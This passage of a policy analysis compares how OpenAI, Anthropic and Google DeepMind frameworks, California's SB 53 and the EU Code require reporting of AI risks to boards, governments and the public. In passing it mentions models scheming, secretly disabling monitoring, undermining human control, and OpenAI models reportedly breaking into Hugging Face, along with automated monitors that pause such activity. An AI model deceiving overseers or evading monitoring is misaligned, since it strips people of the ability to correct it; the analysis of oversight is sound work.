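The phrase about implementation makes OpenAI's channel broader than Anthropic's, which is for reports of noncompliance. An OpenAI tester who thinks the company ran every required test but ran them badly can clearly use it. But the framework doesn't require anyone to tell the board or the SSC about a complaint, even a substantiated one that involves serious danger. Anthropic must promptly notify its board of a complaint like that and report to it quarterly on the others. OpenAI's framework also doesn't guarantee that a complaint about the chief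 executive's decision to overrule the SAG would reach anyone above the chief executive.

OpenAI has since expanded its internal reporting channels outside the framework. In September 2026, it began rolling out a new process for staff to report safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

### Admitting to weaker safeguards

Anthropic's board and trust must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on what rival developers are doing, while OpenAI promises to tell the public if it adjusts its own requirements because of a rival. OpenAI "could adjust" them if another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also "publicly acknowledge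 that we are making the adjustment", keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

The acknowledgment is a notification duty, and its wording is strong because OpenAI's own framework does not permit the adjustment unless the company acknowledges it. Under an ordinary promise to notify, the decision would be valid even if the company never announced it.

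The timing is less clear. The phrase "are making" suggests that OpenAI should tell the public no later than when it makes the change, and in its announcement of version 2, OpenAI wrote that it "would first" confirm the facts and acknowledge the adjustment. Neither text sets a number of days or specifies where the notice has to appear, so a paragraph deep in a system card might be enough.

The duty also has a gap. When the SAG judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning what rivals' models already make possible. Suppose a rival's public model helps nearly as much with a cyberattack as OpenAI's new one. The SAG could conclude, partly for that reason, that OpenAI's planned safeguards are sufficient, and leadership could agree. The rival's release would have influenced the decision, but OpenAI would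 have nothing to acknowledge because it would not have lowered its formal requirements. OpenAI could close most of this gap by promising to disclose whenever the baseline affected the SAG's conclusion.

Version 2 commits OpenAI to publishing information with each major deployment about its tests, its reasons for deploying and, for models beyond the High threshold, its safeguards. The beta had no such clause, though OpenAI notes that it had already published findings for models such as GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI can redact or summarize the information where necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property.

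Neither version obliges OpenAI to tell a government that a model has crossed a threshold. The closest clause, on nuclear and radiological weapons, lists strengthening safeguards "in consultation with appropriate US government actors" as one "potential response". The absence of a duty explains why, when OpenAI delayed Astra in August 2026, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

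### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' complaints

OpenAI gave four reasons for version 2. Stronger models would need safeguards that take more planning across the company. More frequent releases required automated tests that could keep up. OpenAI wanted to share its latest thinking because more developers were building advanced models. The field had also gained a year of experience.

The second reason might explain why OpenAI dropped the monthly report. If models come out every few weeks, a report on each model could seem more useful than a report on each month. But OpenAI doesn't make that argument, and its list of twelve changes mentions neither the monthly report nor the promise to send papers to the board without being asked. The last item, "Clarify the governance process", covers only the SAG's work and its advice to leadership. OpenAI introduced the list as a selection of key changes,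 so the omission doesn't make it inaccurate, but "clarify" understates an edit that removed two commitments to keep the board informed.

Outside reviewers focused on what OpenAI would test for and how good its safeguards had to be. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, welcomed the beta in *OpenAI: Preparedness framework*, writing "I think today is a good day for AI safety" while noting that the document was unfinished (Stein-Perlman, 2023). In 2025 he thought OpenAI had structured version 2 more sensibly and taken the risk of misaligned models inside the company more seriously. But he concluded in his ailabwatch post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that the framework wasn't much of a commitment because OpenAI had not specified how confident it needed to be in its safeguards.

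Mowshowitz objected most sharply to the removal of persuasion from the list of risks. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and said it would handle the subject through other policies. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found this "entirely unpersuasive". He had also put the argument to OpenAI's model o3 and received a recommendation that the company restore persuasion at least as a subject of research.

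These complaints are about thresholds, but a threshold can also trigger a duty to inform, so removing the threshold can remove the duty. In the beta's other invented example, which concerned this risk, a newly trained model scores High on persuasion, the monthly report records the score, and OpenAI sends all the documentation to its leadership and the board. Under version 2, the same score would not require a report to anyone. The SAG might well hear of it informally, but it would have no duty to report it.

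### What the attorneys general obtained

The SSC's position changed again in late October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Its main business became a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a stated mission as well as profit, with a nonprofit holding the power to appoint and remove its directors. OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who obtained 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by a group that regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, describes the concessions that matter for safety.

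The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is now a committee of the nonprofit's board, responsible for "overseeing and reviewing" how the corporation handles safety and security in developing and deploying models. It can require the corporation to reduce a risk, even if that means halting a release. OpenAI also says the committee has the right to approve the corporation's actions "relating to safety and security". When the corporation's directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

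If that description is accurate, the SSC has moved from a power to delay, which it must step in to use, toward a power to refuse. Not For Private Gain itself writes that the committee "supposedly" has this power. Neither the relevant contract nor the board resolution that defines the committee's authority is public, so outsiders don't know which decisions count as safety and security decisions, or whether OpenAI has to wait for an answer before it acts.

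The best evidence about how the SSC works is the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, in Musk v. Altman. He said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, it had asked for more data before its "final review", which had also delayed the model. Kolter said that nobody had resisted. So the committee reviews at least some models before release and sees enough to know what is missing. The testimony doesn't reveal which models the committee delayed, when or why.

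The SSC can halt a release, but it also needs to learn about problems that arise before anyone proposes one. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to disclose how it kept the SSC informed of a series of security incidents in 2026, including the one in which OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face. It found no public sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help with oversight, although the restructuring terms require the corporation to supply the resources and staff that the nonprofit reasonably needs. The committee's members are part-time directors, and without staff to follow the work from week to week, they will find it hard to know which reports to demand. This makes the loss of automatic reports more serious.

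The other difficulty is independence. As of September 2026, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board, so a warning sent from one to the other would mostly reach the same people. The attorneys general tried to address this by giving OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who serves only the nonprofit. After ten months, OpenAI had not named one. It had appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

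The terms did add one regular report, but it is for the public. The corporation must publish an account of its progress toward the mission each year, with the first due about a year after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain wants the report to cover each time the SSC used its powers. As the group describes them, the terms don't specify this.

None of this appears in the Preparedness Framework. Version 2 predates the restructuring, so it describes the SSC as a committee of a single OpenAI board and gives the power to reverse decisions to the board as a whole. It also doesn't mention the committee's authority to delay releases, which OpenAI had announced seven months before publishing version 2. Someone who relied on the framework would therefore underestimate the committee's authority.

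### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company said this was because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds in a document that mostly dates back to 2023. OpenAI had just found that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had made the work more urgent (Fortune, 2026).

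In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security across training as well as deployment. It did not say whether the duties of the SAG, the leadership or the SSC would change, but it did describe a new escalation rule that already applied.

Automated detectors now monitor the internal activity of OpenAI's more capable models during training and tests that involve tools. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something concerning. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless those teams establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they "are expected to pause the activity".

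This rule is much more precise than anything in either version of the framework. It names the recipients and the trigger, and by default the activity should stop if nobody can work out what happened. That takes about an hour if OpenAI meets both targets. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, so OpenAI has some incentive to weaken the rule later. The wording would allow that, because OpenAI "aims" to issue alerts on time, teams are "expected" to pause, and the whole arrangement is the "current implementation", which OpenAI can change without amending the framework.

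The escalation chain OpenAI describes also ends with the three teams, with no mention of telling the SAG, the chief executive or the SSC that a model has probably broken through a critical boundary. Someone surely would tell them in a real case, but the Preparedness Framework (Beta) specified who tells the board, and this duty is worth writing down too. A rule requiring OpenAI to tell the SSC about every highest-priority alert within a day would add almost no work.

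Outside the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has made other promises to inform people. In September 2026 it wrote on X that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing incidents of misalignment, according to Gizmodo, which noted that the company's responsibility to disclose one such incident had become a point of friction. On September 16 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary policy for tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases, along with six reports on worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The Preparedness Framework never promised the public this kind of information.

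OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. Its *Safety* page lists none among its posts from October 7 to November 9. In May 2026, when OpenAI published a separate document on its legal obligations (OpenAI, 2026), it called the framework "the foundation" of its approach. The company was still applying the framework's April 2025 thresholds on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level.

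Not For Private Gain criticizes the delay on two grounds. The first is that OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, and 17 months had passed without an update. This may not be a breach, because the promise was to "review and potentially update", and OpenAI could have reviewed the framework without changing it or telling anyone. The second criticism is stronger. In version 2, OpenAI explained that it had not yet specified safeguards for models at the Critical level because it expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model". It then reached that level before updating the framework. The expectation was only a forecast, but OpenAI had asked readers to rely on it.

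The SSC may have little formal say in what replaces version 2. Under the beta, a proposed amendment went to the SAG, whose chair had to share it with the board. Under version 2, the SAG makes a recommendation and leadership decides, and no one has to send the draft to a director or consult one. The SSC could ask to see the draft, and the board could reverse the decision. The attorneys general's terms may also give the SSC a vote, if rewriting the framework counts as an action relating to safety and security. At Anthropic, the board must approve a new version of the policy before it takes effect.

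## Google DeepMind: internal councils and the aim to inform governments

Google DeepMind relies on internal bodies, and in none of the four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) does it promise to keep a board of directors informed. Since February 2025, these internal bodies have had to approve certain releases in advance. The company named three of them in version 2.0 and has named none since. It also aims to inform governments about some dangerous models. The wording of that aim has barely changed, but edits elsewhere in the FSF have narrowed what it covers.

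| Subject | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approving the response plan when a model nears a CCL | Silent | Governance bodies, with three councils as examples | Silent | Silent |
| Approving the release of a model at a CCL | Silent | "Appropriate corporate governance body" | "Appropriate governance function" | The same, and for the new lower thresholds too |
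| Checking how the company carries out the framework | Silent on who | AGI Safety Council, periodically | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" | The same |
| Informing governments | An idea for future work | "Aim to share information" | "Aim to share relevant information" | The same as 3.0 |

### From no reviewer to three councils

Google DeepMind promised in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) to write a response plan whenever tests showed that a model might soon reach a Critical Capability Level (CCL). If safeguards weren't ready, it would pause deployment or development, or take steps such as running more precise tests. It did not say who would approve the plan or who could order the pause.

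The first version had no commitment to inform a government either, but in a list of future work, Google DeepMind wrote that it was exploring policies for alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model met the early-warning thresholds. In some cases it might also tell them about its planned safeguards and how well those had worked. The item's heading referred to "external authorities", so the bodies probably included governments. Such a policy would have given them notice before a model became dangerous, much earlier than under the clause that Google DeepMind adopted less than nine months later.

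Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) added the reviewers missing from the earlier version. When a model reached an alert threshold, set just short of a CCL, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to review and approve the response plan. The framework's examples were the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. Since a response plan could include halting deployment or further development, a council could demand a pause before the model reached the CCL.

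Before general release, a governance body had to approve a second document, the safety case. This is a structured argument that safeguards have reduced a model's risks to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind explained in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that it now believed all critical capabilities warranted this process. In version 1.0, only one of several possible levels of protection had included a safety case.

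These bodies had more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only recommend. But Google DeepMind introduced the three councils with "such as" and joined them with "and/or", so approval from any one of them, or from another body, would have satisfied the rule. It didn't say who sat on the councils or what would happen if they disagreed.

### The councils lose their names

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) has no governance section and names no council. An "appropriate governance function" must now find the safety case adequate before a release.

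This approval right became stronger in some respects. Version 2.0 required approval only before general availability, whereas 3.0 requires it before any external deployment, including a limited release to a few customers. For models that could speed up or automate AI research, 3.0 also requires approval for large-scale use inside Google. After a release, staff must send the same function any material updates to the safety case.

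Version 3.0 dropped the earlier approval right, however. Google DeepMind still promises a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, but no particular person or body has to approve it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that the model met the alert threshold for cyberattacks. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older test set, but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Version 2.0 would have required a governance body to approve the response plan, whereas version 3.0 let the company settle it at any level, provided the model stayed short of the CCL.

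Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind extended the reviews to internal use because models capable of advanced AI research can pose risks before anyone outside the company uses them. The post doesn't mention the removal of the councils or the approval right. Neither does the section of version 3.0 on past changes, which gives only the dates of earlier versions.

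The councils may well still exist and do the same work. But under version 2.0, a member of parliament could have asked whether the AGI Safety Council had approved the plan for a particular model, and when. If Google now answers that the appropriate governance function approved a release, it is hard to know what to ask next. Readers also can't tell from the framework when the company replaces a council or gives it less senior members.

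The FSF doesn't specify which team assesses risks or whom it reports to, so Google can reorganize this work without amending the framework. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, reported that about 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would move in September from DeepMind to the Google unit that handles public policy and government relations. The move could make the assessors more independent of the people who build the models. It could also expose them to new pressure, since a policy unit presumably wants governments to think well of Google's products.

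### Three sentences on governance

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) restored a governance section of only three sentences. The company says that it has a "well-established and comprehensive" structure, that it has clearly allocated responsibility for risks, and that legal, compliance and safety reviews come with "escalation procedures".

The new section doesn't specify who raises a matter, who receives it or what triggers the procedures, so it is hard to see what would count as a breach. Rijo lists the section among the version's editorial changes, which seems right.

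The binding rules are elsewhere in the document. The governance function must now judge the risk that remains after safeguards (residual risk). It can also let Google skip the full capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers. The rule for internal use now covers "high-risk" deployments instead of "large scale" ones. That is probably an improvement, since a small team using a model to build security infrastructure could do more damage than thousands of employees using it to draft emails.

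However, version 3.1 slightly weakened one commitment. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind promised to update the framework at least once a year, but in 3.1 it promises only to review it that often. The changelog lists six changes but not this one. The company's explanation of 3.1, a short addition to Flynn and his colleagues' post, covers the new, lower capability thresholds and the fuller account of risk management but not the governance section.

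*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a GovAI staff member writing in a personal capacity, calls the update an improvement overall but its governance section "thin". The reviewer points out that Google does not explain who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The reviewer also objects that the framework relies on internal judgment and involves outside experts only "as needed". Anthropic, by comparison, has committed to outside review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions.

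Google's best defense is that its rule on releases matters more than its description of committees. Nobody may release a model at a CCL until the governance function accepts the risk, however often the company reorganizes. A list of councils would soon be out of date in such a large company, and the list in version 2.0 did not rule out other bodies.

That is a decent reason not to name the committees, but it doesn't justify omitting their powers. Google could specify that the people who accept the risk must not report to the head of the model's development team, and it could say whether the chief executive can overrule them. Anthropic and OpenAI both identify who makes the final decision.

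Some evidence also suggests that internal judgment misses problems. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined the company's published argument that its models were incapable of scheming (covertly working against their developers). They found substantive new concerns that affected the argument's scope, and warn that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken safety cases that developers write themselves. Google DeepMind deserves credit for publishing the argument, since outsiders could not otherwise have examined it, but the FSF doesn't require the company to publish its safety cases.

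### The aim to tell governments

The clause on governments first appeared in version 2.0. Version 3.0 changed a few words, and 3.1 left them alone.

| Part | Version 2.0 | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who tells | "We" | "We" |
| Who is told | "Appropriate government authorities", in no particular country | The same |
| Trigger | The company assesses that a model has reached a CCL and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", and sharing would help "the development of safe AI" | The same, except that sharing would help the "safety of frontier AI" |
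| Timing | None given | None given |
| Content | "Information", which may include the model's characteristics, test results and planned safeguards | "Relevant information", with the same examples |
| Verb | "Aim to" | "Aim to" |

Google DeepMind commits only to trying to inform governments, and it decides for itself whether each condition for doing so is met. Anthropic's former commitment to notify the U.S. government was worded more firmly and had only one condition.

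The edits in version 3.0 did little to weaken the clause. The word "relevant" hardly narrows it, and the new purpose may be slightly broader. For example, warning a health ministry so that it can prepare for an engineered outbreak doesn't obviously help anyone develop safe AI, but it could count as contributing to the safety of frontier AI. The February 2025 announcement gave the clause as an example of working with "partners across society". It didn't explain why the aim covers only unmitigated risks, and neither the September 2025 post nor its April 2026 addition discusses the clause.

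The government clause requires an assessment that a model "has reached" a CCL, so it doesn't clearly cover a model that only might have reached one. Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, although later analysis established that it had not. The company applies safeguards to a model in this position as if it had reached the CCL, but it could have done so without having any reason under the FSF to contact an agency.

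Google DeepMind also rewrote the CCLs in version 3.0. The old CBRN level covered models that could substantially help people with few resources who were trying to cause mass casualties. The new one requires "additional expected harm at severe scale". Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert threshold under the old rules. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the new ones, even though it beat Deep Think on one set of biology tests and did about as well on a set of virology tests. The company considers the new definition better calibrated to real-world harm, and it may be. But if a model must also be more capable to meet that definition, governments will be informed later.

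### A model with adequate safeguards

Suppose Google's testers find on March 2 that a new Gemini model has reached the CBRN level. Engineers add filters and identity checks, and staff write a safety case. The governance function accepts the remaining risk on April 10, and Google releases the model on April 15. The FSF does not require Google to tell any outsider about the finding. The government clause doesn't apply because Google considers the risk mitigated, and the framework doesn't commit Google to publishing test results. Google would probably publish them anyway, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro, so an agency could read about the finding around the time of the release.

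Since version 3.0, Google DeepMind can also consider whether other public models are similarly capable and less well protected when it judges the adequacy of its own safeguards. Its framework has no counterpart to Anthropic's approval rule or OpenAI's duty of public acknowledgment for such cases.

If the governance function instead rejected the safety case on April 10, the risk would be unmitigated, but Google could not release the model. The company could then argue that a model confined to its own servers poses no material risk to the public. Version 3.1 doesn't require special safeguards against misuse for internal use, because Google thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough.

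The clause is therefore most likely to matter when something goes wrong after the company has judged a model safe. If hackers stole the weights, they could remove the filters, and Google would have a strong reason under its own policy to contact a government. A new way around a released model's filters could also qualify, but if engineers fixed it quickly, Google might conclude that the risk was mitigated before it had told anyone.

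A narrow trigger avoids sending agencies notices about well-protected models, which they might learn to ignore, and it limits the spread of sensitive information. But a government may need to know that a dangerous capability exists even if one company controls it well, because other developers may soon have it too. The company that wants to sell the model also decides whether its safeguards are good enough, which is the judgment an outsider would most want to check.

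### Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), thresholds below the CCLs for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". There is one for CBRN weapons and one for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. When a model reaches a TCL, Google must assess the residual risk and get the governance function's approval before releasing it.

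Google has no duty to inform anyone outside the company about TCLs, because the government clause still covers only CCLs. For CBRN weapons, whether Google tells a government about an unmitigated risk can therefore depend on the difference between significant and severe harm. The GovAI reviewer complains that Google doesn't explain this difference.

The stealth threshold is defined almost identically to "Instrumental Reasoning Level 1", which was a CCL in versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 3.1 reclassified that level as a TCL and dropped a higher level for models that could undermine human control even while Google monitored their outputs. In 2025, the government clause could therefore have applied to a model that met the old definition and posed an unmitigated risk. It no longer applies to such a model unless the model also reaches one of the remaining CCLs.

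The internal rules for such models became stricter at the same time. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind had called the misalignment levels "illustrative only" and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk, so it could have argued that the government clause didn't cover them. It now has to assess the risk from these models periodically, including when it uses them internally for high-risk work. The change therefore strengthened internal review but softened the aim to inform governments. The changelog mentions the merger of the two risk domains but not its effect on the government clause. Google could bring these models under the clause by adding "or TCL" to the sentence on governments.

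### What governments see anyway

Google already gives governments more than it commits to in the clause. In August 2025, British lawmakers accused the company of a "troubling breach of trust" over its late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust over delayed Gemini* (2025) reports that they also objected to Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in the testing. Google DeepMind then told Fortune that the institute tests its models, including Gemini 2.5.

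Google went further with Gemini 4 Argon, which it initially released only to vetted cybersecurity experts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported on October 1, 2026 that Google was voluntarily giving the U.S. government early access. An agency that can test a model before its general release may learn much more than from a letter about the results, and it doesn't have to wait for Google to find an unmitigated risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also assesses the model against both CCLs and TCLs, so the public can read about thresholds for which the FSF requires no disclosure.

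Google could end the early access or stop publishing such reports without amending or breaking the FSF, though a statute might still require some reporting. The dispute over Gemini 2.5 shows why a written duty would help. The lawmakers could not tell from Google's documents whether their country's testers had seen the model, and Google confirmed this only after the lawmakers complained in public.

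## Whether a removed duty survives in a legal compliance document

A developer that deletes a duty from its safety framework may still have to fulfill it, because a law may require the same thing. Anthropic, for example, addresses the definitions in laws such as California's SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks" outside the RSP. So before recording a duty as gone, a reader should check the law and then the developer's compliance document. The law comes first because it binds the company even on points the document omits.

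The six parts used earlier to compare clauses also apply here, and if anything they matter more. Nearly every law in this area requires some kind of "report", so a search for that word will find many clauses that have little to do with the removed duty.

### What California and the EU require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its stricter duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all far exceed that figure. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES).

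The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the rules in the EU's AI Act. Developers can choose another method, but the Commission has had the power to enforce those rules since August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The deadlines are in the Code's safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces. Reports go to the Commission's AI Office and, in some cases, to national authorities.

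| Rule | What the developer sends | Trigger | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Incident report | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | Disclosure to a suitable authority, such as the police | The incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The calendar | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
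| EU Code | Unredacted safety framework | A new or updated framework | Five business days after internal approval |
| EU Code | Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable | Release on the EU market | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report |
| EU Code | Incident report | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days |
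| EU Code | Incident report | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | Five days |
| EU Code | Incident report | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Incident report | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers theft of model weights, tampering with them, and loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. An incident without harm qualifies only if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

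The EU Code sets a lower threshold for reporting and requires it sooner. A single death is enough, and the developer must report when it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved and send a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

CalMatters (2025) noted that nobody can get California's incident reports through a public-records request, and that the copies sent to state leaders may be redacted to protect trade secrets. From January 2027, OES must produce an anonymized annual report on the incidents it has reviewed.

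### Directors and staff

Neither set of rules restores the old duties to send safety papers to a board before a release. The EU Code presumes that a developer has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, a board committee or another suitable independent body oversees systemic risk and someone is responsible for assuring that body that the safeguards are adequate. The Code sets no deadline for telling directors about a test result or an incident.

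SB 53 does give directors one regular source of information. A large developer must provide an anonymous channel for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can use it to report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The developer must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer doesn't have to share it with that person.

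This rule adds the most at OpenAI, whose Preparedness Framework doesn't require anyone to tell a director about a staff complaint. If a tester now reports through the statutory channel that the chief executive has illegally approved a dangerous release, the company's directors should receive the complaint within about three months. Anthropic's board already gets quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance, so the rule's main addition there is the monthly reply to the employee. Any employee can use either company's own channel, but the statutory channel is open to fewer people.

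California also forbids retaliation against these employees for taking the same kinds of concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the company has no duty to report such a danger to OES.

The EU Code gives staff weaker protection, listing non-retaliation against people who inform the authorities as one example of a healthy risk culture. A separate EU directive protects whistleblowers more generally. The experts who led the drafting thought the existing protections were limited and recommended that the AI Office open its own channel for AI whistleblowers.

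### A dangerous finding is not an incident

Anthropic formerly had to notify the U.S. government when a model required more than the ASL-2 safeguards. The table compares this duty with the incident reports that developers must now submit.

| Case | Anthropic's former notice | SB 53 incident report | EU Code incident report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests show that an unreleased model could help a science graduate make a chemical weapon | Yes | No | No |
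| Anthropic can't rule out that the model has this ability | Yes | No | No |
| Thieves copy the weights of a model that already has ASL-3 safeguards, and nobody is hurt | No, the duty arose earlier | No | Yes, within five days |
| An attacker uses a released model to make a nerve agent that kills three people | No, the duty arose earlier | Probably not, since the law defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 casualties | Yes, within 10 days |
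| The same attack kills 60 people | No, the duty arose earlier | Yes, within 15 days | Yes, within 10 days |
| A model secretly disables its monitoring during ordinary work, which shows a much higher risk of catastrophe | Only if this means that the model needs stronger safeguards | Yes, within 15 days | Only if it leads to a listed harm or breach |

There is almost no overlap between the old notice and the incident reports required by law. The notice would have given an agency time to prepare before anything went wrong, whereas an incident report mostly helps it respond afterwards and prevent a repeat. Incident reports also cover events that the notice never did, including a model's own deception. The legal duty has a different purpose and isn't simply a weaker version of the promise, so the notice remains "removed" under the method used here.

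The other legal reports come closer to replacing the removed duty. Suppose Anthropic discovers in January that a new model gives dangerous help with pathogens, uses the model internally while it builds safeguards, and releases it in June. Under version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic's duty to notify a U.S. agency would have begun in January, with no deadline. SB 53 requires Anthropic to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the June release, and the AI Office would get the full Model Report under the EU Code at about the same time.

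Between January and June, the most relevant duty is the three-monthly summary to OES, which covers risk "resulting from internal use". Anthropic might reasonably judge that its own vetted staff are unlikely to make a pathogen. The summary could then be accurate and reassuring without detailing what other people could do with the model. Even if it did describe the capability, the warning would go to California rather than the federal government. SB 53 expressly allows OES to pass incident reports on to federal agencies, but not the internal-use summaries, which OES must restrict to personnel with a specific need to know.

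The EU Code requires one advance warning that none of the three voluntary frameworks promised. For most risks, a developer must estimate, in the framework it gives the AI Office, when it will have a model beyond the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. The AI Office could receive this forecast months before any test result. But forecasts are easy to get wrong, and the Code doesn't require the developer to tell the AI Office on the day it has such a model.

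### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as the company's official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the one it keeps for the EU Code.

The new document goes further on incidents than the Preparedness Framework, which has no procedure for reporting them to an authority. OpenAI says it investigates possible AI safety incidents under an internal response plan, decides whether the law requires a report, and if so gathers the information for "appropriate authorities within the required deadlines". It also considers whether to contact anyone else, including under its voluntary commitments.

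The document doesn't state the 15-day and 24-hour deadlines, so a reader has to look them up in the statute. The response plan determines how OpenAI notifies "appropriate internal teams", but OpenAI doesn't say whether those include the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The document doesn't bring back the monthly report to directors that OpenAI dropped in 2025, or the safety drills.

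For EU purposes, OpenAI assigns oversight of systemic risk to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in Europe. This gives the AI Office a clear point of contact, but a subsidiary's directors don't normally control what the parent company trains or releases, so a warning that reached only the Irish board might not reach anyone able to stop a model. In the United States, the responsible company is OpenAI OpCo LLC. SB 53 requires a developer to share staff reports with its own officers and directors every quarter. If the developer is OpenAI OpCo, the law may not guarantee that the reports reach the SSC, a committee of the nonprofit foundation.

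When OpenAI makes material updates to the compliance document, staff do have to present them to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight", and OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI calls the foundation of its approach, has no such rule for its own updates. The "for oversight" wording doesn't require the SSC to approve an update, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether staff must present it before it takes effect.

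The Frontier Governance Framework also restores much of the coverage of persuasion risk that OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, now as "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. But OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand, and no test score triggers a report to directors.

The compliance document also falls short of the Preparedness Framework elsewhere. It covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks from models that circumvent oversight, whereas the Preparedness Framework requires a report on any significant new agent before OpenAI uses it internally. It omits the framework's promise to acknowledge publicly when OpenAI loosens its requirements because of a rival. It mentions employees who escalate an incident but gives them no channel or protection from retaliation,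 so they must rely on SB 53 and OpenAI's separate policy on raising concerns for both.

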